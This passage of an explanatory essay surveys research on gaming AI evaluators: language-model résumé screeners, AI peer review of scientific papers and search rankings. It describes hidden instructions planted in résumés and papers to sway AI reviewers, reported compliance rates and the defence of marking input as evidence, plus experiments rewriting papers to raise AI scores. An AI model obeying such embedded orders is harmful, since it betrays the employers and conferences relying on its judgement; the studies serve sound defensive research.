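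An applicant learns very little from thirty encounters with a screener, because she sees only an invitation or silence. On Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs, about 7% of applications led the employer to contact the worker. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) estimates that using an AI writing tool raised this rate by 3.56 percentage points. To detect a gain of that size from her own results, at two standard errors, a worker would need about 500 applications written with the tool and 500 without. The average worker in the study's data sent 21 applications in eight months, so a broker such as a résumé-writing service is far better placed to detect such a gain.

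Practising on a copy of the screener is quicker. Anyone can rent a language model, and Cohen and colleagues also point to Resume Matcher, an open-source program that imitates employers' keyword software. The job seeker usually doesn't know which model the employer uses, so the value of practice depends on whether an application that scores well with one model also scores well with others. In an audit by Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, nine models each scored eleven AI-written cover letters for the same candidate. The correlation between two models' rankings of the letters averaged 0.63 when they saw only the letter, and 0.27 when they also saw the CV. A letter tuned to one model should therefore do somewhat better with the others, but the benefit should be much smaller when they also see the CV.

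When employers share a screener, its mistakes also fall on the same applicants. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If ten employers use screeners with unrelated errors, about six in a million qualified applicants will be rejected by all ten. If the employers use the same screener and it treats a résumé the same way each time, 30% will. Real cases fall in between, since jobs differ and the models' scores vary from run to run. Using different suppliers may not help much, because the nine models in the audit agreed closely on which candidates were better, with an average correlation above 0.9. Much of that agreement must reflect real qualifications, but an applicant whom all the models underrate for the same reason will be at a disadvantage whichever one an employer uses.

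### A preference for AI prose

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a screening model favours text it wrote itself. They started with 2,245 résumés that real job seekers had written before language models were in common use. In each résumé, they replaced only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which candidates introduce themselves, and left the jobs, degrees and skills unchanged. A language model wrote each new summary from the rest of the résumé, in 32 to 84 words, the range covering the middle half of the human-written summaries.

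Nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote summaries in this way. Each model then acted as the evaluator. It received its own summary and the human's summary of the same person, in random order, and picked the stronger. It did not receive the rest of the résumé or a job description.

Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones, possibly because theirs were better. Xu and colleagues therefore adjusted for measurable features of the text, including length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The larger models still favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that the model picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The smallest model showed no such preference.

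The researchers also asked 18 people to judge 30 pairs of summaries each without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama consistently chose their own summaries over the human ones, even when the judges thought the human summary was better. The check was small, with three judges for each comparison, but it suggests that the models were rewarding something other than clear writing.

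"Self-preference" may be a misleading name for this bias. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek's, it preferred DeepSeek's by 39 percentage points. After the adjustment for text features, DeepSeek-V3 favoured itself over the other two models by only 12 and 15.5 points, and neither of the others showed a clear preference for its own work. Adjusting for human judgments instead changed which model looked biased. Most of the large gap between human and AI summaries therefore seems to come from a general preference for AI prose, so an applicant can benefit by using any good model, without guessing which one the employer uses.

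### From pairs to shortlists

To see how this preference might affect hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each run included two versions of five people's résumés, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the evaluator's own model. The evaluator picked four of the ten résumés for interview. An unbiased evaluator would pick two of each kind on average. Over 30 runs per occupation, the versions with the model's summary were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Read as a ratio, a 60% advantage means about two and a half of the four places. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

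Real hiring differs from the simulation in ways that would probably shrink the effect. Half of the simulated applicants used the evaluator's own model, and the other half used no AI. As more applicants adopt AI, fewer human-written résumés are left to beat, and the advantage disappears if everyone's résumé has the same style. Applicants also normally differ in their qualifications, which settle many comparisons before style matters, and recruiters may overrule the software. Each person in the simulation competed against himself, so no one lost a place to a rival with the same qualifications. The experiment shows that applicants can game these screeners, but not how many real people have lost interviews as a result.

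Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the evaluator to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text and to judge only its quality. In the second, they took a majority vote among the evaluator and two small models that had little preference for their own writing.

| Evaluator | Bias before | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
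| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote cut the bias by more than half for all three evaluators, and the instruction did so only for Llama. But the vote would have halved the bias even if the two small models had chosen at random. They would have agreed half the time, making the panel's choice random in those cases, which would bring GPT-4o's bias from 82% down to 41%. The vote reduced bias more than that, but a screener that chooses partly at random is less biased without being better at finding good candidates. Xu and colleagues report how much bias remained, but not whether the panel picked stronger résumés. Castleman and colleagues found that larger models generally choose the better-qualified candidate more reliably, so letting two small models outvote a large one could lead to worse choices.

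Instructions meant to remove a bias can also reverse it. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that screening models favoured candidates who expressed trust in AI over equally qualified candidates who were sceptical. An applicant who knew this could exploit it by adding a single sentence expressing trust in AI. The study tested several instructions to remove the bias, and in some settings they led the models to favour the sceptics instead.

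A cruder trick is to hide an order to the screener in the résumé. Models in the audit by Roy and colleagues complied with such orders up to about 96% of the time. Clearly marking the résumé as evidence, separate from the employer's instructions, cut compliance to below 6%. This defence works because orders to the screener have no legitimate place in a résumé. A filter can't simply strip out polished prose, because it is a legitimate part of a résumé.

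### Two tickets

Cohen and colleagues propose a "two-ticket" scheme to give every applicant the benefit of a good writing tool. The employer uses its own language model to rewrite each submitted résumé, scores both versions, and compares the higher score with the pass mark.

Two applicants, Anna and Ben, have equally good original résumés that fall just below the passing threshold. Anna has a strong writing tool that produces a passing version 80% of the time. Ben has no tool, so he always fails. The employer then adds its own tool, which succeeds 60% of the time. Anna now fails only if both tools fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of cases. Ben fails whenever the employer's tool fails, which happens in 40% of cases.

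| | Anna passes | Ben passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted résumé only | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| One rewrite by the employer | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Two rewrites by the employer | 96.8% | 84% | 12.8 points |

Each rewrite multiplies the gap by the employer's failure rate of 0.4. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that the scheme never widens the gap between two people with the same original résumé. Their proof assumes that a better score on any feature never lowers the total, that the stronger tool tends to give better results than the weaker one whatever the résumé, and that rewriting replaces the old style completely but leaves the facts alone. It also assumes that the employer keeps the same pass mark after introducing the scheme and that each applicant submits whichever version scores higher, which in practice requires some way of testing them.

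Keeping the pass mark fixed is a strong requirement. In the model, the employer sets the mark so that no unqualified applicant passes. The mark can stay there as long as the employer's tool is no stronger than the best one applicants have. A stronger tool might lift some unqualified applicants over it. In a second theorem, repeated rewriting makes the gap shrink exponentially toward zero, provided that the employer's tool is at least as strong as the applicants' best. Both conditions hold only if the two tools are equally strong. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to raise the mark anyway once more applicants reached it.

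In trials with 520 résumés from the technology sector, Cohen and colleagues gave half the applicants GPT-4o and the other half a weaker tool or none, then scored the résumés with Resume Matcher. For a product manager's job, the scheme cut the gap in acceptance between qualified applicants with GPT-4o and those with no tool from 10 points to 5. For a designer's job, the gap fell from 27 points to 1. When the second group had GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offered free at the time, the gap was small to begin with and hardly changed. Even with two tickets, the screener accepted only about 14% of the qualified product managers.

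If the screener is a language model, the scheme might also offset the preference that Xu and colleagues found, because every applicant would have one version in the model's own style. Resume Matcher only compares words, so the trials can't show whether this works. The employer would also be judging people on sentences they never wrote. The researchers told the models not to add facts and found no inventions in the rewrites they sampled, but an honest applicant could lose the job because of a single false qualification.

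### When people read the applications

Field studies of writing tools have so far mostly involved human employers. The largest, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), was an experiment on an online job platform in June and July 2021. The platform randomly offered half of 480,948 new job seekers a program that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style but could not write text of its own. Job seekers offered the program were 8% more likely to get hired in their first month, and the writing of the weakest writers improved most.

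Employers paid the people they hired from this group 10% more per hour and were no less satisfied with them. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the corrections made it easier to see what an applicant could do. In that case, the gain came mostly from improvement rather than gaming. The experiment did not measure whether other applicants lost jobs as a result.

When language models write whole applications, by contrast, the applications can become less informative to employers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job took time, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language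 models spread, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated that if proposals carried no information, the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation based on data from before language models, not from observed hires. They suggest that able workers would lose out, because able workers on the platform tended to ask for higher pay and needed a way to justify it.

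Cui and colleagues used the same platform to study a one-click tool that writes cover letters. It helped weak writers most. Workers who used it heard back from employers more often, but the estimate of that gain is imprecise, and the effect faded after two months. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 51%. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI help also improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to.

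Human employers on Freelancer.com stopped trusting tailored cover letters once such letters became common. A fixed AI screener would not make that adjustment. In the audit by Pagan and colleagues, all nine models rewarded a cover letter's similarity to the job advertisement more than any other feature. Similarity is close to tailoring, which had stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com.

### Experience, money or a matching model

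Because every applicant in the audit uses AI, it also comes closest to separating the advantage of paying for a tool from that of matching the employer's model. Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of these models, all commercial services, then scored the applications, producing 414,000 scores. The other two, small models that a person can run on a laptop for free, only wrote letters.

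Writing a letter with the same model that evaluated it helped a little. When evaluators saw both the letter and the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above its average on a ten-point scale, and GPT-5-mini rated its own 0.19 points above. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters. Letters by models small enough to run on a laptop did badly with every evaluator. In head-to-head comparisons, letters by the best commercial model won 56% of the time, and those by Llama 3.1 8B won only 36%.

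Money may matter less than Pagan and colleagues suggest when they take this as a disadvantage for people who can't afford a subscription. Somebody without a subscription is more likely to use a free chatbot than to install a model on a laptop. GPT-4o-mini, the free option in the trials by Cohen and colleagues, wrote the second most popular letters when evaluators saw only the letter. When they also saw the CV, it fell slightly below average but still did better than the laptop models. Newer models did not always beat older ones. On Freelancer.com, the letter-writing tool was open only to members paying at least $8.95 a month, but those members already submitted 85% of applications in the data, so most of their rivals had it too.

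The harm to other applicants in the audit was modest but not negligible. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters written by one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters written by another. In the worst pairing of models, the difference in letters pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. This was on top of about two who were displaced even when everyone used the same model, because of random variation and other effects of adding a letter. The researchers had matched the CVs to the jobs, so the candidates had not chosen to apply.

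Experience has helped workers most visibly through reputation. As cover letters lost their value on Freelancer.com, the link between a worker's past reviews and replies from employers grew 5% stronger. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Having a good reputation is different from knowing how a screener works, and none of these studies follows job seekers through repeated applications to the same AI screener.

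An experienced applicant can still learn what the evaluators reward. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of the letters explained the evaluators' preferences almost as well as knowing which model had written them. DeepSeek-R1-8B, one of the laptop models, lost points partly because its letters averaged only 288 words and evaluators rewarded length. An applicant who knew this could ask the same free model for a longer letter that follows the advertisement more closely.

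## AI review of scientific papers

Journals and scientific conferences choose papers by peer review, in which researchers from the same field read a submission, criticise it and usually score it. An active research group may send a dozen papers a year to the same few conferences. If one AI system reviews them all, the group could learn what earns good reviews, much as PTE coaches learn from their clients' scores.

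AI researchers have gone furthest in trying AI review on their own papers, partly because submissions to their conferences have outgrown the supply of reviewers. AAAI, one of the largest conferences, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes how the organisers gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review.

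### From the AAAI pilot to undeclared use

The AAAI system read each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. When the organisers planted 783 errors in published papers, the system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a language model given a single prompt.

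The AI review appeared beside at least two human reviews in the first of two rounds, where senior committee members could consult it in deciding which papers went forward. It gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. But only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. An author who had fooled this system would therefore have gained little.

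Some respondents still worried that authors would start writing for the AI. A 2026 blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, argues that this can happen even when a tool only informs human reviewers, because authors put their effort into whatever the tool checks and neglect the rest.

Later conferences have mostly kept AI in an advisory role. According to its *Call for Papers*, AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics, gives every submission an AI review of its factual correctness and hides that review from the human reviewers until they have written their own. AAAI announced two reviews and one "non-decisional" AI review per paper for the first round of its 2027 meeting, although another of its pages mentions three reviewers and no AI. Agents4Science, a small 2025 conference that invited papers written by AI, was an exception. Three language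 models reviewed each submission, and only papers above a certain score went on to human experts.

Undeclared use gives authors more reason to write for an AI reader, because those reviews carry scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and at least 8,015 papers (41%) had received one or more of these reviews. Such software makes mistakes, but an ICLR author had a fair chance of receiving an AI-generated review without being told.

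Bans don't fully prevent this. ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, randomly assigned some of its reviewers to a policy that either prohibited language models or allowed limited help from them. In Dudík (2026), *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway. The assigned policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. That is mildly reassuring about AI assistance, but the experiment compared more AI use with less and did not examine papers that authors had tuned for an AI reader.

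### Three experiments in raising the score

Three experiments published in 2026 tuned papers this way. The narrowest, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract. A program wrote four rewordings of the abstract, had an AI reviewer score the paper six times with each, and kept the best one if its average score beat the current version's. It repeated this five times, which took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

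The researchers then collected eight fresh reviews of the paper with the new abstract and compared them with eight reviews of the original. They counted a success only if the score rose by a statistically significant amount. On 80 rejected conference papers, the best of three rewording strategies succeeded about 38% of the time. Successful papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages exclude the failures, and if those papers gained nothing, the average gain across all papers would be between a third and half a point.

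Picking the best of three strategies also makes a success by chance more likely. At the significance level used, chance alone could produce successes on up to 15% of papers, which is well below 38% but too much to ignore. The study reports that over 60% of papers' scores rose by some amount, but this is much weaker evidence. If the researchers chose the best strategy after the final scoring, up to 75% of papers could show a rise by chance, because even an unchanged paper rescored three times could get at least one higher average.

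An author usually won't know which model will read the paper. When the reviewing model or its instructions differed from those used for the rewording, the method generally succeeded less often, but the papers it worked on gained about as much. The method also worked less well on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, where it produced significant gains on four with Gemini and one with GPT. Those papers are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up a smaller part of what the model reads.

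When only the abstract was rewritten, the AI reviewers raised their marks for soundness and contribution more than for presentation, even though the methods and results were unchanged. The abstract made up only 3.5% of a conference paper's text. One of the three rewriting strategies deliberately exaggerated the findings, so its gains could come from false claims. Another kept the meaning the same and still raised scores, though less often than a free rewrite did.

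Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, asked it to rewrite the whole paper to score higher, and submitted the result to an AI reviewer. They call this "paper laundering", and it costs about $0.25 a paper. They tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on 60 ICLR papers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

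Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust", but their prompts also allowed changes to content. In one prompt, they asked the model to address every weakness, add missing content and citations, and deepen the analysis of existing results. The model ran no new experiments, and they found that most of its more substantive additions were interpretations the data did not support. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore come from invented content, and some from explanations that made a paper clearer.

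The largest of the three, *Review Arcade*, used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for ten rounds. In the strictest setting, where the instructions allowed only surface edits, 36% of papers scored higher after ten rounds than at the start and 22% scored lower.

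| Experiment | Papers | What could change | AI reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* | 80 rejected conference papers and 20 journal papers | Abstract only | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 Mini | About 38% of conference papers gained significantly, by 1.31 or 0.88 points on average |
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 conference papers | Whole paper, including added discussion and citations | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average gain of 0.45 points over all papers |
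| *Review Arcade* | 984 conference papers | Whole paper, surface edits only in the strictest setting | Qwen3.6-35B | 36% rose, 22% fell |

### Edits compared with rescoring

Of the three, only *Review Arcade* reports how often scores change without any edits. It had the same model score each original paper ten more times and compared the last score with the first.

| Setting | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
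|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Surface edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Prompt modelled on Baumann and colleagues' | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything goes, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

With surface edits, 36% of papers rose, but about 27% rose without any edits, so the editing made the difference for about one paper in eleven. Rises outnumbered falls by 14 percentage points with the edits, while falls slightly outnumbered rises without them. Rejected papers benefited most, and 42% of them rose with surface edits while 19% fell.

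Prompts that allowed the model to invent results did not help. The model rarely invented any and mostly added material about methods instead. The researchers suspect that these additions contradicted other parts of the paper and that the AI reviewer sometimes detected this.

*Review Arcade* found only a tiny effect, which it did not count as significant, from the prompt modelled on the one from Baumann and colleagues. Its version left out the instructions that invited changes of substance, which is probably one reason the result differed from the earlier experiment. It also used a much smaller model that anyone can run locally, and the choice of model clearly matters, since GPT-5.4 was a more effective rewriter than GPT-5.1 in the earlier experiment.

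The scoring scales may also explain part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues let the AI reviewer give scores such as 6.3, so small improvements showed up. ACL Rolling Review uses a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A gain of 0.45 on the first scale is 5% of its range, which is equivalent to 0.2 points on the second, less than half a step. Many improvements of that size would not change the score.

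The experiments also handled bad edits differently. The abstract program discarded any rewording that did not score higher than the current version. *Review Arcade* carried each accepted edit into the next round whether or not the score had risen, and measured the tenth version instead of the best one. Scores fell for 22% of its papers, but that share would probably be smaller among authors trying to raise their scores, because they would keep the best version.

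Other results also suggest that no single figure describes how easily AI reviewers can be gamed. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* reports that changing only the presentation raised scores by at least one point out of 10 in 75.1% of attempts. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* used two models to shift the rhetoric of 120 ICLR submissions in opposite directions along six dimensions, producing 4,200 versions. The effect of the rhetoric depended on the reviewing model, how strict it was and the paper's starting score.

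None of the three main experiments had human experts review each paper before and after editing, which would be the obvious held-out check. *Review Arcade* acknowledges this and leaves open how far its edits count as gaming. The small human check in LLM-REVal, described earlier, found that AI reviewers can overrate AI-written papers, but it compared different papers rather than two versions of the same paper.

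### How noise hides gaming and rewards persistence

AI reviewers often give the same paper different scores. In *56.5% Score Drift*, Voss (2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which language models reviewed ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. In *Review Arcade*, four models scored each paper three times, and at least one of the three scores differed for 40.5% of papers.

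Noise in AI review scores makes gaming hard to detect, because a conference with only one AI score for a paper can't tell whether a high score reflects good work, a well-tuned abstract or luck. Authors also have trouble telling whether their edits improved a score, like PTE candidates who credit a coach for a result that was due to luck.

An author who can run the AI reviewer privately can reduce the noise in its scores by averaging repeated reviews. Suppose that the underlying average scores of different wordings of an abstract have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and that each single review adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. An author who scores 20 versions once each and keeps the best will see a gain of about 1.7 points, but only 0.3 of it will remain when the conference scores the paper again. If the author scores each version six times and picks the one with the highest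 average, the apparent gain falls to about 1 point, but the lasting gain rises to 0.6.

So repeated tries help more when each version is reviewed several times. That takes 120 reviews instead of 20, which is how many the abstract program ran for most papers, at a dollar per paper. For one paper on which the normal procedure had worked poorly, the researchers increased the budget about 17-fold and gained roughly another point. One hand-picked paper is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

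Running the AI review several times would not protect a conference from gaming. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* found that two of its three strategies made the reviewer's scores both higher and more consistent. An editor who reran the review to check whether a high score was luck would see the same favourable verdict and might trust it more.

Human reviewers are noisy too. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, two committees judged the same papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are less harmful because they differ from person to person and partly cancel out, and because a trick that works on one reviewer may not work on the next. In their simulations, scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, compared with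 about 0.14 for human reviewers. Two findings count against the possibility that AI reviewers agree more because they are better at recognising quality. Their scores had a correlation of just 0.15 with human scores, and real AI-generated reviews at ICLR predicted the final decisions less well than human reviews did.

### Hidden instructions

Some authors have tried a blunter method, hiding instructions in their papers for an AI reviewer to be favourable. The text may be tiny or the same colour as its background, so that human readers miss it. This is the résumé trick from the previous section, and here there is evidence that people ordinarily use it. *'Give this paper a good review'* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes how Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct in published work, found such an instruction inside a figure in a preprint, a paper posted online before formal publication.

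Other papers with hidden instructions passed review and were published in journals. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted one in November 2026 for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*. ICML forbids hidden instructions and rejects papers that contain them without review. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, treats them as an ethics violation, and new guidelines in South Korea also ban them, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

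These cases show that authors try to game AI reviewers, which is most of what a level-two claim requires. Nobody knows whether the instructions raised any real score, because it isn't known which of the papers went to an AI reviewer or what it would have written without the instructions. As with résumés, hidden instructions are easier to ban than polished wording. ICML's rules allow authors to use language models in writing, and a paper tuned for an AI reviewer may look like any other paper that went through an editing tool.

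### The case for AI review

The strongest evidence for AI review concerns how useful its criticism is. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to help authors improve their work before submitting it to a journal. The service's human reviews were unusually good. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated theirs high or very high in quality.

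Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts in two setups, one with the human experts' instructions and the other with a tailored prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews with authorship hidden. King and Worthington report that it ranked the AI review above the human one in 87 to 100% of pairs. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and no invented sources.

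An AI judge may simply prefer AI prose, as the screening models did with résumés. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also had former editors of major journals judge a sample of the pairs, and the editors preferred the AI reviews too. Together, their study and the AAAI survey are good evidence that authors would get more useful comments from a current model than from many human reviewers.

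It is weaker evidence for letting a model decide what to publish. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI can help improve papers but argues that the decision still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts. The Harvard service asked Claude only for advice, and researchers wrote their drafts for human experts, so they had no reason to tune them for Claude. A model can give excellent criticism of such drafts and still be easy to game once its score determines who gets published. King and Worthington say they did not measure the collective consequences of a switch to AI review.

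### Frequent authors and newcomers

There is still no evidence that frequent authors gain more from AI review than newcomers do. None of these experiments followed real authors from one conference to the next. They show how a program can change any author's paper in an afternoon.

Experienced participants would have some advantage under the AAAI arrangement because they saw more AI reviews. A group that submitted twelve papers received twelve AI reviews, compared with one for a newcomer with a single paper. Committee members also saw AI reviews of the papers they were judging, alongside the human reviews. But the AI reviews had no scores, so participants could learn less from them about what the system rewarded than they could have from graded reviews.

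Authors can also learn much of this without experience. Biswas and colleagues published details of the prompts for each stage of the AAAI system, and anyone can rent a similar model. ICML 2026 offered authors AI feedback through a Google tool before the deadline. A student submitting a first paper can therefore practise on a stand-in reviewer for a dollar, which a PTE candidate can't do with Pearson's scorer. Publishing the prompts narrows the gap between insiders and outsiders, but it also makes practice easier for anyone who wants to game the system.

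Cheap tools could make the method so common that its advantage disappears. AISTATS accepts around 25% of submissions, so if every author gained half a point, roughly the same papers would get in. Authors who didn't know about the method or refused to use it would lose out. Competing to please one reviewer could also make papers sound more alike, which would be worse for readers. Baumann and colleagues found that the openings of their 60 papers became 6.5% more similar to one another after rewriting.

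Established authors keep one clear advantage at AISTATS, which limits submissions to protect reviewers' time. An author with an earlier paper at one of four leading conferences may appear on up to 12 submissions, and anyone else on up to three. If both submitted the maximum and each paper had an independent 25% chance of acceptance, the established author would have a 97% chance of getting at least one paper accepted, compared with 58% for the other author. The established author would also see four times as many AI reviews.

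The same conference could help to show whether that experience matters. Its human reviewers write their reviews before they see the AI's, so the official AI review can't influence their scores. Those scores are therefore an independent check, provided the reviewers don't consult a model of their own. If frequent authors' AI reviews became more favorable from year to year while their human scores stayed flat, that would be good evidence that they were adapting to the AI evaluator.

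## Web search rankings and AI answer engines

Website owners have been adapting to search engines since long before anyone used language models to mark essays or read résumés. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing a page or site so that it appears higher in the results. SEO was a $76 billion business in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Much of it is harmless or useful, since clear headings and fast loading help readers as well as rankings.

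Optimisers get far more feedback than the other participants described so far. A PTE candidate sees a handful of scores at most a dozen times a year. A website owner can run the same search every morning, see the order of the results and read the full text of every page that ranked higher. An agency with a few hundred clients can do this for thousands of searches at once.

However, Google keeps changing its evaluator. Its August 2026 spam update was its third of the year, according to PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026). Web search is therefore a long-running test of whether frequent updates can keep up with an industry of paid brokers.

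### A year of product reviews

The most detailed outside record is *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues. They saved the top 20 results for each of 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They first ran the searches in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking in that time.

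The researchers chose product reviews because reviewers often earn money from affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. A site that depends on commissions needs visitors, and it may attract them more cheaply by improving its search ranking than by testing products.

The researchers queried Bing and DuckDuckGo directly and reached Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes searches on to Google. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research search engine with a simple, published ranking method that nobody has a commercial reason to game.

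| | Startpage (Google) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Results that looked like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Spam sites among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in ChatNoir's collection of popular web pages had affiliate links, so the commercial engines returned them at 12 to 18 times the background rate. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because people searching for the best headphones want reviews, which often carry affiliate links. ChatNoir's search results are a fairer comparison, but they included fewer reviews. If the ratio of affiliate pages to reviews had been the same on the other engines as on ChatNoir, affiliate pages would have made up about 25% of Startpage's results instead of 29%, and about 27% of Bing's instead of 42%. This rough adjustment leaves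 a small excess for Google and a large one for Bing.

On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, longer text, simpler sentences and more repetitive wording, the opposite of what a reader would hope for. These averages, taken over all the pages at each rank, predict an individual page's position poorly and don't show that optimisation caused the high rankings. Bevendorff and colleagues also cite an earlier user study of medical websites in which people judged the more heavily optimised pages to be less expert.

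Google's updates worked for a while. Outright spam sites usually disappeared soon after one. The more persistent "review farms", which turn out large numbers of shallow product lists, often vanished within two weeks, at least temporarily. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages in Google's results dropped after the updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023, but rose gradually between updates. The study gives no average duration for the effect, but the first two updates were about five months apart and the last two about seven weeks apart, so the recovery took weeks or months. Pearson's template detector similarly became less effective between releases.

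The updates did have some effect. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, and Bing cut the number of links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Over the same year, the vocabulary of the results became more repetitive on every engine. Bevendorff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that quality may not have improved even where spam declined. However, repetitiveness is only a rough proxy for quality, and the study did not test the recommended products themselves.

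### Copying the page at the top

Real search results mix the effects of text, reputation, links and updates, so researchers have built small ranking competitions in which they control everything except what the players write. *CSP* (2025), a simulator for such competitions, describes the usual form. The organiser gives every player a starting document, and all the players want to rank highly for the same search. In each round the players edit their documents, a program ranks them, and everyone sees the ranking and can read the other documents before editing again.

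*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that losing players tend to copy the winner, whether the competition is among humans, among language models or between the two. Their documents grow more alike from round to round, so searchers have less variety.

Copying the top-ranked page is a sensible response to an evaluator whose rules are hidden. Suppose a ranking program orders pages by how close their number of mentions of the search term is to an undisclosed ideal. Three pages mention the term 2, 6 and 12 times, and the page with 6 comes first, followed by the page with 2. The ideal must be above 4, because it is closer to 6 than to 2, and below 7, because it is closer to 2 than to 12. A newcomer who sees only this ranking and copies the winner's 6 mentions is therefore less than two mentions from the ideal.

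*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) reports a more general result from earlier game theory by Raifer and colleagues. They assumed that a document's score rises to a single peak and then falls, as when a search engine rewards a few extra keywords but penalises stuffing, and that publishers don't know where the peak is. Under these assumptions, copying the documents that ranked highest in the past is a "minimax regret equilibrium". A publisher's regret is the gap between its result and the best it could have achieved had it known the peak. Copying minimises the largest possible regret, and no publisher can reduce it further by being the only one to change strategy.

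An experienced publisher can benefit only for a limited time from knowing what the ranking rewards, because a winning web page is public and a competitor can imitate it the same afternoon. A PTE coach's template, by contrast, stays inside the test room. The competitions leave out factors that competitors can't copy, above all the standing of the site that hosts the page.

### Renting out a good name

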